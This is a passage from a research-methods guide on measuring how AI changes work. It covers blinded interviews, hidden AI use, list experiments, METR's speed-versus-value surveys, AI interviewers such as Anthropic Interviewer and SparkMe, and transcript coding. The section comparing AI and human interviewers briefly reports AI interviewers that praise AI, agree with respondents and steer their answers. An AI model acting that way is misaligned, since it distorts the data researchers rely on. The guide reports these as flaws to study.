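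METR found no sign of strong pressure in these follow-ups, but it had seen only summaries. It recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option such as "below 1 per cent" or a blank where respondents could enter any percentage. A researcher can reasonably go back to respondents when a question is ambiguous, provided they do so with people on both sides. An employer who has just bought an AI tool and sends round an "AI productivity survey" makes a milder version of the same mistake.

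### Interviewers who don't know what the study is about

The Qualitative Impact Protocol, or QuIP, takes neutral wording much further by hiding the subject of the study from both the interviewer and the person being interviewed. If an interviewer from a seed project asks a farmer whether the seed helped, the farmer may say yes out of politeness or in the hope of getting more seed. In *Assessing rural transformations*, Copestake and Remnant describe piloting the protocol on rural development projects in Malawi and Ethiopia.

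Under the protocol, the field researchers know neither who commissioned the study nor which project it concerns (Remnant, 2017). According to the Government Outcomes Lab, the researchers ask people about the main changes in their lives over a fixed period, and then about the causes. If a farmer in a seed project credits the rain for her better harvest, the interviewer has no reason to steer her back to the seed. An analyst who took no part in the fieldwork then labels the statements about causes. BetterEvaluation's *Qualitative impact assessment protocol* calls withholding the project's details "blindfolding" rather than "blinding", because the arrangement is voluntary and anyone can end it at any time. The University of Bath, where the protocol originated, says that evaluators have used it in more than 20 countries. The protocol plausibly reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to find what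 one expects, but that claim comes largely from the people who developed the method.

Researchers studying AI can keep the interviewer blind quite easily by hiring someone from outside who doesn't know which tool the firm bought, which office got it first or who is paying. The first half of the interview guide covers tasks, hours, software, staffing, checking and colleagues. The second half covers AI and stays in a sealed envelope until the first is finished. The blinding has to end at that point, because the interviewer needs to know about the tool to ask for a demonstration of it.

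It is much harder to hide a study's focus on AI from the workers than from the interviewers. Recruiting through a banner inside an AI product, or screening people for weekly AI use, reveals the subject before the interview begins. In a firm that launched a chatbot last month, everybody will guess. Consent is a further difficulty. If researchers tell workers beforehand that the study is about AI, only the interviewers remain unaware of it. Researchers could instead describe the study as one about changes in people's work, including software, staffing and rules, then reveal the focus on AI at the end and offer to delete the answers. That offer has to be genuine, because by then a worker may have described using a tool that her employer forbids.

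Even a partly blinded interview can record what people bring up unprompted, which an ordinary one can't. If 25 of 40 accountants credit the bank feed for their faster close and 12 credit the AI tool before anyone has asked about either, a researcher should hesitate to attribute most of the change to AI. But unprompted mentions are imperfect evidence of cause. AI is in the news every day, unlike bank feeds, so people may name it simply because it comes to mind, and those who don't name it may still be using it.

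### Why workers keep quiet about AI

Several people Xia and colleagues interviewed kept their AI use from coworkers, for different reasons. A trainee solicitor thought it best not to mention AI to older colleagues, who looked down on it. A cybersecurity engineer believed that everyone around her used AI, but wouldn't say that she did while her employer's AI policies were still in draft. A social media manager used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and let her think he had done it himself. "She thought I was a genius," he said, and he liked being the person others came to with problems.

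Earlier research mostly attributed such hiding to shame or the wish for status. Xia and colleagues add that some people take pride in removing the traces. One lecturer avoided words such as "delves", which his university's guidance lists as signs of AI use by students, to keep his own voice. People like him see editing the output until nobody can tell as part of doing the job well, so an interviewer who asks why they conceal their AI use misdescribes what they do.

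Others didn't talk about AI because they or their colleagues saw no reason to discuss it. A data analyst at a mental health charity would have loved to explain how she got her results, but her colleagues only wanted the answer. A professor said she didn't talk about AI because she wouldn't talk about how she used Excel either. People may therefore leave AI out of the first half of a blindfolded interview because of shame, pride, caution or boredom, so the interviewer has to ask about it directly in the second half.

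The researchers recruited these workers through Prolific rather than through their employers, which probably made it easier for the workers to talk. But the researchers excluded anyone whose organisation explicitly prohibited generative AI, the group with the most reason to hide using it.

The best-known attempt to measure how much hiding AI use distorts the figures concerns students. For *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) surveyed 338 students about their own and their peers' use of AI. About 60 per cent said they used it, but the students estimated that around 90 per cent of their peers did. In a podcast interview for Chicago Booth Review, *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Alex Imas says students most commonly reported using AI zero to one day a week themselves, while their median estimate for others was four to five days.

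The UChicago Data Science Institute explains that every student is also somebody's peer, so asking students about themselves and about their peers should produce roughly the same number. If it doesn't, something is distorting one of the results. The researchers think it is social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the speaker look good. They showed the gap to a second group of students, who mostly attributed it to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. Imas estimates the true figure at about 90 per cent.

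That goes further than the evidence allows. Students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, as KQED points out, because a student with ChatGPT open in a lecture is easier to notice and remember than one who isn't using it. The second group could say why they thought people would lie, but not how many had. Without records of actual use, it is safer to treat 60 and 90 per cent as two biased answers, with the truth probably somewhere between them.

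Workers may instead overstate their own use. Imas expects this where an employer pushes AI, and the same pair of questions should then show a gap in the opposite direction. The pair is therefore useful in a workplace survey even if nobody knows exactly how much people use AI. If accountants say that they use the tool daily and that their colleagues hardly ever do, the researcher has reason to suspect that the accountants are exaggerating to please management.

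### Letting people answer safely

Survey researchers have two older techniques for protecting individual answers. One is the list experiment, which Nguyen and Goto (2024) used with Vietnamese undergraduates in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*. A random half of the respondents sees a list of, for example, four harmless activities, and the other half sees the same list plus a sensitive one, such as "used AI against my employer's rules". Everyone reports only how many items apply to them, so nobody has to admit to the sensitive one. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, about 40 per cent of respondents have done it.

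With the other technique, randomised response, each person secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads and tells the truth if it lands tails. If 70 per cent say yes, 50 points come from the coin and 20 from the half who answered truthfully, so the estimate is again 40 per cent.

This protection makes estimates less precise. With 400 respondents, a direct question has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the coin method and, under ordinary assumptions about the spread of answers, 20 for the list method. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of such methods, warns that they sometimes confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. Imas adds that hiding an answer behind chance works better against outside sanctions than against shame, because a person who doesn't want to admit something to herself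 won't admit it even when her answer is hidden.

Both techniques produce a percentage for a group, so an interviewer can't use them to learn what one accountant did. Wording matters more in interviews. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) studied shame and guilt about AI among computing students in 19 interviews, without asking about either. Interviewers asked about responsibilities, norms and whom students told, and let feelings come up in the answers. The interviewers were trained undergraduates, so no student had to admit anything to a professor.

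The questionnaire for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' dependence on AI, reminded people that some dependence is harmless, as with glasses. This makes it easier to admit to a habit, though it may also encourage people to report one they barely have. *Academics and Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 214 university teachers using concrete questions, such as whether they would share their prompts, rather than asking outright whether AI was necessary, which invites cautious answers. Answers to indirect questions are harder to interpret, because a lecturer who won't share a prompt may be embarrassed by it or may have included exam questions in it.

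None of this will help much if the accountant thinks her boss will read the transcript. Researchers can recruit outside the firm, or recruit inside it and agree in writing that the employer gets no transcripts and no results for small teams. They should hold the interview on their own video account, since the firm may be able to see recordings made on its account. Anthropic's staff questionnaire starts with the employee's name, and a question about their team comes soon after. Names let researchers match answers to usage records, which is valuable, but an engineer who finds that Claude slows him down has to tell the company that makes it under his own name.

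### Speed and value

People who answer honestly can still mislead a researcher if they have a different quantity in mind. Suppose an analyst works 40 hours a week and writes reports. AI halves the time she needs for each report and lets her build interactive dashboards, which used to take so long that she never made any.

| | Before AI | With AI | The new mix, done without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 10 at 4 hours = 40 hours | 15 at 2 hours = 30 hours | 15 at 4 hours = 60 hours |
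| Dashboards | none | 20 at half an hour = 10 hours | 20 at 8 hours = 160 hours |
| Total hours | 40 | 40 | 220 |

If a researcher asks the worker how long this week's work would have taken without AI, the truthful answer is 220 hours, so AI has made her 5.5 times as fast. If the researcher asks how long her old work takes now, the answer is 20 hours instead of 40, so AI has made her 2 times as fast. If a dashboard is worth a tenth of a report, her week used to produce the value of 10 reports and now produces the value of 17, from 15 reports and dashboards worth 2 more, so the value of her work is 1.7 times what it was.

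In a note on how people switch between tasks, METR (2026) shows that the gain in value should normally fall between the two speed figures. In one example, an engineer divides eight hours between documents, which AI doesn't speed up, and changes to a program, which AI makes five times faster. The gain in speed is 67 per cent on the old mix of tasks and 200 per cent on the new one. The gain in value is 124 per cent, under METR's assumption about how the two kinds of work combine.

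The analyst's 1.7 is lower than both of her speed figures because METR's result holds only for people who judge AI's benefits correctly and spend their time accordingly. She doesn't do this, since an hour on reports produces half a report, while an hour on dashboards produces only as much value as a fifth of a report. If she had spent all 40 hours on reports, she would have written 20 and doubled her value, assuming there was demand for that many.

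METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it easy a "Cadillac task". Kwa (2026), a researcher there, lists examples from his own organisation, such as building a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. Such work can produce very large speedup estimates. When METR (2026) analysed transcripts from seven of its technical staff, it estimated that AI had cut the time for the tasks they used it on by a factor of 1.5 to 13, and treated this as a soft upper limit on the true gain.

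METR then tried to measure value directly. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people in technical jobs. Academics and doctoral students were the largest group, with 129 people, ahead of 87 software engineers, 71 other researchers and 48 people who had founded or managed something. It defined value as what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable, and approached it with three questions:

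- How many months would it have taken you, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's?
- If your team had to replace you with people just like you but without AI, how many would it need?
- What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI?

In another question, respondents estimated how long the tasks would have taken without AI. The median speedup was 3x, while the median gain in value was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. For one of the value questions, respondents also estimated a gain of 1.3x a year earlier and predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

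METR had predicted the direction of the gap but expected it to be larger. It was thinking of people such as an academic who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. That alone produces a speed gain of 3.9x (0.9 + 0.1 × 30), even if the website hardly matters. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's staff surveys also think of their new mix of tasks when they estimate their productivity. If so, the median of 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026, which Kwa cites, may reflect speed more than value.

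METR asked about the same thing in several ways so that it could check whether each person's answers were consistent. It gave respondents points for suspicious answers, for example if they reported that value had fallen while speed had risen, or if their "months" and "replacements" answers differed by a factor of three or more. It removed the 10 of 359 people with more than five points. The answers to the value questions were moderately correlated. But the "months" and "fraction" answers differed noticeably, although they should have implied the same change in value, since someone who would have needed two months should also say that half the value would remain. METR can't say which version people understood better.

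Consistent answers can still be wrong, and METR has several reasons to doubt the ones it collected. In its own 2025 trial, developers had overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. In the new survey, METR's staff reported the lowest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about that trial. METR also examined seven people who had claimed a gain of 10x or more on at least two value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more, and thought a fifth was producing a lot of work without a matching increase in value. It couldn't judge the other two.

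The sample was also far from random. METR recruited people through GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's own contacts, and only about 2 per cent of those it emailed took part, so people with strong views on AI may well be over-represented. METR tried to check the answers by asking what share of their salary respondents would give up to keep AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29 per cent, which seems to fit a large gain. But METR had a language model estimate the salaries, some people offered more than they earned, and employers benefit most from an employee's extra output. METR would now prefer to take the tools away from some respondents for a month, so that the question has real consequences.

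For future surveys, METR recommends asking fewer questions, surveying the same people every year, and asking managers or productivity researchers how much more value employees produce. Managers may be better judges of whether anyone needed the dashboards, but they are less likely to know about the 45 minutes the accountant spends checking the AI's work. Researchers can ask the accountant about her hours and the controller who receives her file about its value. They could ask the controller which parts of this month's file she used and which she wouldn't have missed.

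## Choosing the interviewer: a person, an observer on site or an AI

To put these questions to the accountant, a researcher can talk to her for an hour, sit in her office through an entire close, or send her a link to an AI interviewer, a language model that conducts the interview by text or voice.

Suppose a team can pay one researcher for 70 working days. If she can arrange, conduct and write up two interviews a day, she can talk to 140 accountants. She could instead spend the 70 days in one accounting department and get to know perhaps thirty people well. With an AI interviewer, she would spend most of her time writing and testing its instructions. After that, a thousand interviews would take her little more work than a hundred, though the team would still have to pay the respondents. These figures are rough guesses, but the proportions are realistic.

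| | Person | Observer on site | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Follows up surprises, asks to see the work | Sees habits, interruptions and contact with colleagues | Asks many questions, but often moves on too early |
| Main cost | Hours of skilled time for every interview | Months of time, and an employer's permission | Building and testing; each further interview is cheap |
| Usual number of people | 15 to 50 | A few dozen at one or two sites | Hundreds to tens of thousands |
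| Typical error | Steering the answers; respondents who want to impress | Taking one workplace for all of them | Shallow answers, agreeing with the respondent, people who give up |

A good human interviewer notices when an accountant hesitates before saying she checks everything, and asks her to open last month's file. He can also set aside the interview guide to follow up when she mentions something nobody had thought of. But he may nod at the answers he was hoping for, and after many interviews he may interpret new answers to fit what earlier people told him.

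### Eight months in one company

Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and Aruna Ranganathan, an associate professor there, combined interviews with observation. They studied a US technology company of about 200 people from April to December 2025 and published initial findings in Harvard Business Review in February 2026. The Star's *AI promised to save time. Researchers find it’s doing the opposite* (2026) reports that the company offered subscriptions to commercial AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them.

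The researchers observed the company in person two days a week for eight months, or about 70 days, and monitored its internal communication channels. Ye told Counts, who interviewed her for the university, that she attended meetings, joined in everyday conversations and watched how people moved between tasks and which tools they used for each. She also conducted more than 40 semi-structured interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. She asked them to walk her through their workflows, then asked what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before, where their time went and how they felt at the end of the day.

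Ye and Ranganathan started without a fixed hypothesis about whether AI reduces work, and came to think that it intensified work in three ways. First, people took on work that used to belong to someone else, or that nobody would have attempted, so their idea of "my job" widened. Second, work spread into breaks, because starting a task now took only a prompt, and people sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening. Third, people kept more things going at once. They ran AI processes in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings, and Willison (2026) quotes the researchers' example of workers who wrote code by hand while AI generated an alternative version.

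An interview alone would probably have missed some of this. Few people would mention a prompt they typed during lunch when asked about their working hours, because it hardly feels like work.

Ye was most surprised that people described single moments differently from their work as a whole. When they talked about prompting and experimenting, they spoke of momentum and of being able to do more. When they considered their work overall, some said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect. Both descriptions can be true, since a day of exciting half-hours can still be exhausting. A researcher who only asks for a demonstration of the tool will hear mostly about momentum, so she should also ask how a whole week now compares with one before AI.

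The study is good evidence that these three patterns occur, but weak evidence of how common they are or how much AI contributed to them. It covers one company, in an industry where people take to new software easily, and has no comparison group, such as a similar company without the tools. If the company had also been chasing a product deadline that autumn, people would have worked through lunch anyway. The people who used AI chose to, and those who volunteer for new tools may also volunteer for extra work. Ye appears to rely on people's memories of work before AI, whereas Barley started observing his two radiology departments before the scanners arrived.

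Press accounts went further than the researchers. The Star's article says that growing workloads led to burnout and weaker decision-making, while Ye told Counts only that constant switching can impair judgement and increase errors. The researchers would have needed a count of errors to show that switching did increase them. Willison's summary refers to a study "of 200 employees", but 200 is the size of the company, and the researchers interviewed about 40 people. Ye and Ranganathan describe the research as still in progress.

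### Following the same people

An observer who can't spend eight months in a company can shadow a few workers, following each one through the day and noting what happens as it happens. Shadowing works best with repeated interviews. A researcher might shadow the accountant during the March close, before her firm buys the AI tool, interview her that evening about what he saw, and come back in June and September.

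An interviewer who returns to the same worker doesn't have to ask her to remember how she worked in March. If she said then that she had phoned four department heads about the budget, he can read her answer back and ask whom she phoned this time. He can also see how her work changes. She might check every figure in June but only the totals in September, and a single interview would have recorded one of these as her way of working. By the third visit, she may also trust him enough to mention a tool her employer forbids.

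Interviewing the same people again also makes estimates of change more precise. Accountants differ a lot from each other, and when researchers interview new people each time, those differences add noise to the comparison. Suppose the time for the management commentary varies between accountants with a standard deviation *s* of 40 minutes in both rounds, and the correlation *r* between each person's two times is 0.8. If researchers return to the same *n* people, the standard error of the average change is *s*√(2(1 − *r*)/*n*). With 30 people, that is 4.6 minutes, which gives a margin of error of about 9 minutes. With 30 new people in the second round, the margin would be about 20 minutes, and researchers would need 150 people per round to reduce it to 9.

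Some people will drop out between rounds of interviews, and they may be the ones who hated the tool or lost their jobs. An accountant who knows that someone will ask about her commentary every quarter may also start timing herself. Repeated interviews also don't reveal what caused a change. If a bank feed arrived in the same month as the AI tool, the interviews would reflect the effects of both.

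AI interviewers make it much cheaper to interview the same people repeatedly, but comparing their answers over time requires keeping the interviewer the same. In *AI Conversational Interviewing*, Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026) tested their interviewer with OpenAI's GPT-5 when it came out, but returned to the older GPT-4o because GPT-5 lost focus and asked too many follow-up questions. If a company switches models between two monthly surveys, longer or gloomier answers in the second may be due to the new model.

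### How Anthropic Interviewer works

Anthropic (2025) built Anthropic Interviewer, which runs on Claude and works in three stages.

In the planning stage, Anthropic's researchers write a system prompt, the instructions given to a model before a conversation. The prompt contains the research goal, advice on good interviewing and the researchers' hypotheses about the group. The model uses this prompt to draft questions and an order for the conversation, and the researchers edit the plan. In the interviewing stage, the model chats with each person for 10 to 15 minutes, following the plan but adapting to the answers. In the analysis stage, the model and a researcher use the transcripts and the plan to answer the research questions and pick out quotations. A separate AI tool groups the transcripts by theme and counts how many people raised each one.

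Giving the interviewer the hypotheses is the opposite of the blindfolding in the QuIP protocol. A model given the hypothesis that creative workers fear for their reputation may ask more about reputation. But Anthropic published the transcripts, with the participants' consent, so outsiders can check what the model asked. This is an advantage over most interview studies, which keep their transcripts confidential.

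In December 2025 Anthropic reported a first test on 1,250 people recruited through crowdwork platforms, all of whom had a different main job. A thousand came from the general workforce, most commonly from education, computing and the arts. Another 125 were creatives, nearly half of them writers, and 125 were scientists from more than 50 disciplines. One person doing four interviews a day would have needed about 312 working days to interview them all.

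In a survey that accompanied the interviews, 86 per cent of the general group said AI saved them time, and 65 per cent were satisfied with its role in their work. In the interviews, however, 69 per cent mentioned a social stigma around using AI at work. One fact-checker, who told nobody how they worked, had kept silent when a colleague spoke of hating AI. Fifty-five per cent expressed anxiety about AI's effect on their future, while 41 per cent felt secure and thought human skills irreplaceable. Forty-eight per cent had considered moving towards work in which they would oversee AI systems.

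Among the creatives, 97 per cent said AI saved them time and 68 per cent said it improved the quality of their work. One photographer had cut delivery times from 12 weeks to about 3. Seventy per cent said they were trying to manage what their peers thought. All 125 wanted to keep control of their work, but many admitted that the AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One musician conceded that a plugin had most of the control.

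The scientists mostly used AI for reading the literature, programming and writing, and much less for forming hypotheses or running experiments. Trust and reliability problems were the main barrier in 79 per cent of their interviews. A mathematician said checking the output took about as much time as the AI had saved. Even so, 91 per cent wanted more help from AI in their research.

Everyone who took the survey answered the question about saving time, but the 69 per cent figure for stigma counts people who mentioned it in conversation, so it depends partly on whether the interviewer brought it up.

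Anthropic lists several limits. Crowdwork platforms introduce selection bias, and participants knew that an AI was asking them about AI, which may have changed their answers. The sample was mainly Western, and a single round of interviews can't show whether early enthusiasm lasts. The interviewer only reads text, so it can miss emotions that a voice or face would show. What people said may differ from what they do, and their descriptions did differ from Claude's usage data. The design can't establish whether AI caused the gains people reported.

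The short interviews also make it hard to study workflows. In 10 to 15 minutes, an interviewer can't take the accountant through a whole monthly close, ask about last year's file and ask how the work would have been done without AI. The test is therefore more useful for learning how people feel about AI than for learning how their work has changed step by step.

### How SparkMe chooses the next question

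Most AI interviewers get general advice, such as to follow up on interesting answers, and the model works out for itself when to dig and when to move on. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, replaced part of this with a calculation. They score an interview as

*U* = α*C* − β*L* + γ*E*

where *C* is how fully the answers cover the subtopics in the interview guide, *E* is how fully they cover relevant subtopics that the guide didn't anticipate, and *L* is the cost of the questions to the respondent. The weights α, β and γ depend on what the researcher cares about.

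In the published tests, the guide had 48 subtopics. Fully covering one of them added 1/48 of a point, covering an unplanned one added 1/24, and each question after the tenth subtracted 1/72. At those weights, a question after the tenth is worth asking if it is likely to cover at least two-thirds of a planned subtopic or one-third of an unplanned one.

SparkMe divides the work between three agents. One talks to the respondent. Another takes notes and marks a subtopic as covered once the answers describe a situation, a task, what the person did and the result. The third, the planner, runs after every second question. It simulates several ways the conversation could continue, each three questions long with made-up answers, and estimates how much each would add to the score.

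Suppose the accountant says she hardly phones the department heads any more, and the next subtopic in the guide is training. The planner simulates one conversation that moves on to training and another that stays with the phone calls. In the second, the simulated accountant says she used to hear about suppliers in trouble on those calls. This conversation scores higher because the guide doesn't cover lost contact, so the planner adds that topic to the agenda. The agent interviewing the real accountant then asks her about the calls and responds to what she actually says.

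Anugraha and colleagues first tested SparkMe on 200 simulated workers, language models that each had a profile based on a real survey response. SparkMe covered 97.7 per cent of the guide, against 93.0 per cent for the best of four other AI interviewers. They then randomly assigned 70 workers from seven professions to interviews about AI in their jobs, half with SparkMe and half with a rival system, MimiTalk. On five-point scales, the workers rated SparkMe 4.1 for depth and MimiTalk 3.1. Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research, who didn't know which system had produced each transcript, rated SparkMe's follow-up questions 3.85 and MimiTalk's 2.70.

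The gains in depth and follow-up look solid, since workers and experts agree on them. The results for unanticipated topics are less convincing. By the researchers' measure, none came up in MimiTalk's 35 interviews with real workers. It is hard to believe that 35 people talked about their jobs for up to 45 minutes without bringing up anything relevant outside the guide, so the measure probably favours the kind of topic that SparkMe is built to find.

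SparkMe's planning may also steer people's answers. In one published example, a simulated lawyer says that a false statement from an AI once exposed a gap in his research. The interviewer then asks how he *intentionally* designs his use of AI to create such moments, and he describes a method. A human lawyer who had no such method might also invent one to be polite. The experts rated SparkMe slightly lower than MimiTalk on letting participants shape their own accounts (3.75 against 4.20), but with 20 transcripts the difference may be due to chance. The researchers' own check found very few leading questions from either system.

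Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) object in *InterviewPlayground* that SparkMe's simulated workers were all "professional" and "confident", whereas real people forget things, ramble and hold back. Their own simulated respondents vary in six such traits. Each has 200 invented memories, and a forgetful respondent sometimes retrieves the wrong ones. They also ran the same five AI interviewers with 450 real people on three topics, including generative AI in knowledge work. The simulated and real results had an average correlation of 0.86 across 12 measures of interview quality. A research team can therefore use simulations like these to reject a poor interviewer before it interviews real people. The simulations don't yet include hostile respondents, and they can't show whether a real accountant's answers are true.

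### AI and human interviewers compared

None of SparkMe's tests included a human interviewer, and Anugraha and colleagues advise comparing such systems with experts before relying on them. Other researchers have made that comparison, mostly with students and on topics other than work.

In *Conducting Qualitative Interviews with AI*, Chopra and Haaland (2023) had an AI interview 381 people about why they didn't own stocks. Many of them thought of investing as picking winners, which takes knowledge and time. According to *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025), the interviews predicted choices that the same people made in a survey eight months later. This is better evidence of accuracy than most AI interview studies offer, because answers given just to please the AI would have predicted those choices less well. It doesn't show whether a human interviewer would have learned more.

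Geiecke and Jaravel asked sociology doctoral students to grade 20 AI-led text interviews against what a human expert could have achieved in the same chat window. On a scale where 3 meant an average expert, the mean grade was 2.95, and none of the 40 grades was a 5. The graders often disagreed, and the correlation between two people's grades for the same transcript was only 0.41.

A further test compared four kinds of interview. The human interviewers were doctoral students or recent graduates, and the graders didn't know which kind of interview each transcript came from. They graded each interview against an imagined human expert, who either typed or met the respondent in person.

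| Interview | Mean grade against an expert who types | Mean grade against an expert in person |
|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, typing | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, typing | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, by voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each mean is based on 15 to 17 grades, so a difference of less than about 0.8 could easily be chance. The difference between the talking AI and a person in the room is too small to tell which was better. The clearest difference is between people who met their respondents and people who typed to them, which suggests that taking away a human interviewer's voice and face lowers grades more than replacing a typing human with a typing AI. The graders read transcripts and didn't hear recordings, so they couldn't give interviewers credit for pausing at the right moment.

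An earlier paper, also titled *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2025), randomly assigned university students to an AI or a human interviewer and found data of comparable quality in a small sample. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) did much the same with 41 students in Copenhagen, who were interviewed about asking for help with their studies. They call theirs the first direct comparison, but two came before it. Their human interviewers had some training but weren't experts. Everyone typed, and both groups used the same interview guide.

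Both kinds of interview had a median length of just under half an hour. The AI took 3 seconds to produce a question and the humans took 39, so the AI asked 31 questions on average and the humans 14. Students wrote 65 per cent more text in total for the AI. Each answer was shorter, at 112 characters against 150, though that difference could be chance. Two raters scored how specific the answers were on a five-point scale, and answers to the humans scored slightly higher, at 3.8 against 3.6. The sample is so small that the humans' true lead could be as large as 0.7 points, or the AI could be ahead.

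Five of the 20 students with an AI interviewer used a button to skip questions, 22 times in total, while none of the 21 with a human interviewer did. The accountant might skip the question about checking. Guven and colleagues also discarded four AI interviews from the first day, when the system repeated questions and in one case produced long irrelevant passages. Excluding them is fair in a test of what a working system can do, but a team planning its own study should take such failures into account.

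The AI interviewer was a small model that ran on the university's own computer. This is useful for workplace studies because what an accountant says about her employer doesn't go to an AI company, and the company can't update the model halfway through the study.

In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI voice model interview 15 students, using a simple guide about AI in studies and jobs, and labelled all 428 of its turns to see what kinds of questions it asked. The model asked for more detail or an example in only 4.9 per cent of them. More than a quarter of the turns with a question contained several, although the model's instructions were to ask one at a time, and students often answered only the first. The model also volunteered opinions. When a student said that companies might train staff with AI simulations, it replied that this could speed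 up learning and improve accuracy. Such praise for AI is a serious fault in an interviewer when the study is about how AI changes work.

Five of the 15 felt more comfortable because nobody was watching or judging them. But one said they "didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into the answers. An AI interviewer may therefore make it easier for the accountant to admit that she uses a forbidden tool, though she may give less detail about how she uses it.

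These exact rates will soon be out of date, because the models in all these comparisons are well behind those of late 2026 and a researcher can also program a system to reject any turn with two questions. How people respond to a machine may change more slowly. On present evidence, an AI interviewer can replace a briefly trained assistant who types questions from a fixed guide. For an open-ended inquiry into one profession's work, an experienced person is still the safer choice, and the AI is best used to find out which of a thousand people that person should interview.

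### Why satisfied respondents can be wrong

After Anthropic's interviews, 97.6 per cent of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, 97 per cent felt the conversation had captured their thoughts well, and 99 per cent would recommend the format. Anthropic calls these results remarkably positive. They show that people found the interview pleasant, which matters if researchers want to interview them again, but they are poor evidence that the answers were accurate.

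The accountant mentioned earlier says that AI saves her three hours a month, but her time sheets show two. If the interviewer records three hours, it has captured her thoughts perfectly, and she may give it a 7. Her rating measures how well the transcript matches what she believes, so to find the mistake, a researcher has to check her belief against what happened.

Satisfaction isn't a reliable sign of rich answers. Geiecke and Jaravel describe an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues in which people were more satisfied with an AI interviewer than with a system that always asked the same follow-up questions, but their answers were no richer. An interviewer that agrees with everything may please people most while distorting what they say. Respondents also tend to agree with whatever they are asked to confirm. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a chatbot classified people's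 answers during the survey, and some of its errors slipped through for this reason.

Ratings also come only from people who stay to the end. Wuttke and colleagues assigned 1,039 people in Germany to an AI interview about migration but could analyse only 571. The researchers had to drop about a quarter of the 1,039 because they couldn't match their interviews to their questionnaires. Many others gave up, especially those who had to speak instead of type. Those who finished rated the AI interview at least as highly as an ordinary questionnaire on most points, but many said they would prefer the questionnaire next time.

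Preferences between AI and human interviewers are just as inconsistent. Most of Chopra and Haaland's respondents preferred the AI. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 38 per cent of 66 participants leaned towards a human interviewer, 20 per cent leaned towards an AI, and the rest chose the midpoint.

When nearly everyone gives a high rating, the ratings can't separate good interviews from bad ones. A more informative test would have the AI and a human interviewer each ask a randomly chosen half of a firm's accountants how long their last close took, then check which set of answers is closer to the time sheets.

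## Turning transcripts into findings

Forty hour-long interviews with accountants produce about 350,000 words. To compare and count what people said, researchers label passages by theme, which is called transcript coding. Before they can report that most accountants check the AI's text line by line, for example, they must decide which passages count as checking. Readers rarely see these decisions, which can change a published percentage by ten points or more.

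### Building a codebook

The researchers first read several transcripts in full, then reread them and write a short label, or code, next to each passage that bears on their question. Suppose an accountant says, "I used to ring round the departments about the differences. Now the tool gives me a reason and I only ring if it looks odd." A researcher might label this "fewer calls to colleagues" and "checks only what looks odd".

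The number of labels, or codes, grows quickly. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an interview study of how professionals make sense of AI, produced 841 first-level codes and 213 broader ones from 49 hours of recordings. One author did all the labelling, so there is no second person's work to compare it with.

To count anything, researchers need fewer codes and clear rules. They write these into a codebook, which might contain an entry like this one:

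| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Code | Time saved |
| Definition | The worker says that a task she has done took less time because of AI |
| Apply to | "The commentary used to take me all morning" |
| Don't apply to | Hopes ("it should save us days") or other people's savings |
| Borderline case | The draft is faster but checking takes as long: use "time moved to checking" |

Two or more people then label the same transcripts separately, compare the results and rewrite the entries that caused disagreements. They also have to relabel anything they labelled under the old rules. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) went through three such rounds before three researchers labelled 2,560 messages from schoolteachers and other educators to an AI platform. They recorded borderline cases and their decision on each.

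Once researchers see a pattern, they look for cases that don't fit it. If a study of forty people reports no exceptions, the researchers probably didn't look for any. For example, if accountants who save time on budget differences seem to talk less to department heads, the researchers should search the transcripts for one who saves time and talks to them more. She may spend the free hour visiting the warehouse, while the others' managers have filled it with more files. The finding then becomes narrower and more useful.

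The codes in the accountant example came from the text. Researchers can also fix their codes in advance, for example by using the list of ways a monthly close can change. Fixed codes make studies easier to compare and prevent researchers from choosing the most striking themes afterwards. But if lost contact with colleagues isn't on the list, it won't appear in the results. Codes from the text avoid this problem, though researchers who discover a theme in forty transcripts and count it in the same forty may be counting it only because it stood out to them. A sensible compromise is to start with a fixed list, add codes during the first ten or so transcripts, and then apply the finished codebook to every transcript.

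### How far two coders agree

Suppose two researchers read 100 transcripts and decide for each one whether the code "time saved" applies.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First coder: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 85 transcripts, so their raw agreement is 85 per cent. But they would often have agreed by luck. If the first coder handed out her 30 per cent of yeses at random and the second did the same with his 25 per cent, both would say yes to 7.5 per cent of transcripts (0.30 × 0.25) and no to 52.5 per cent (0.70 × 0.75). They would agree on 60 per cent without reading a word. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

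κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

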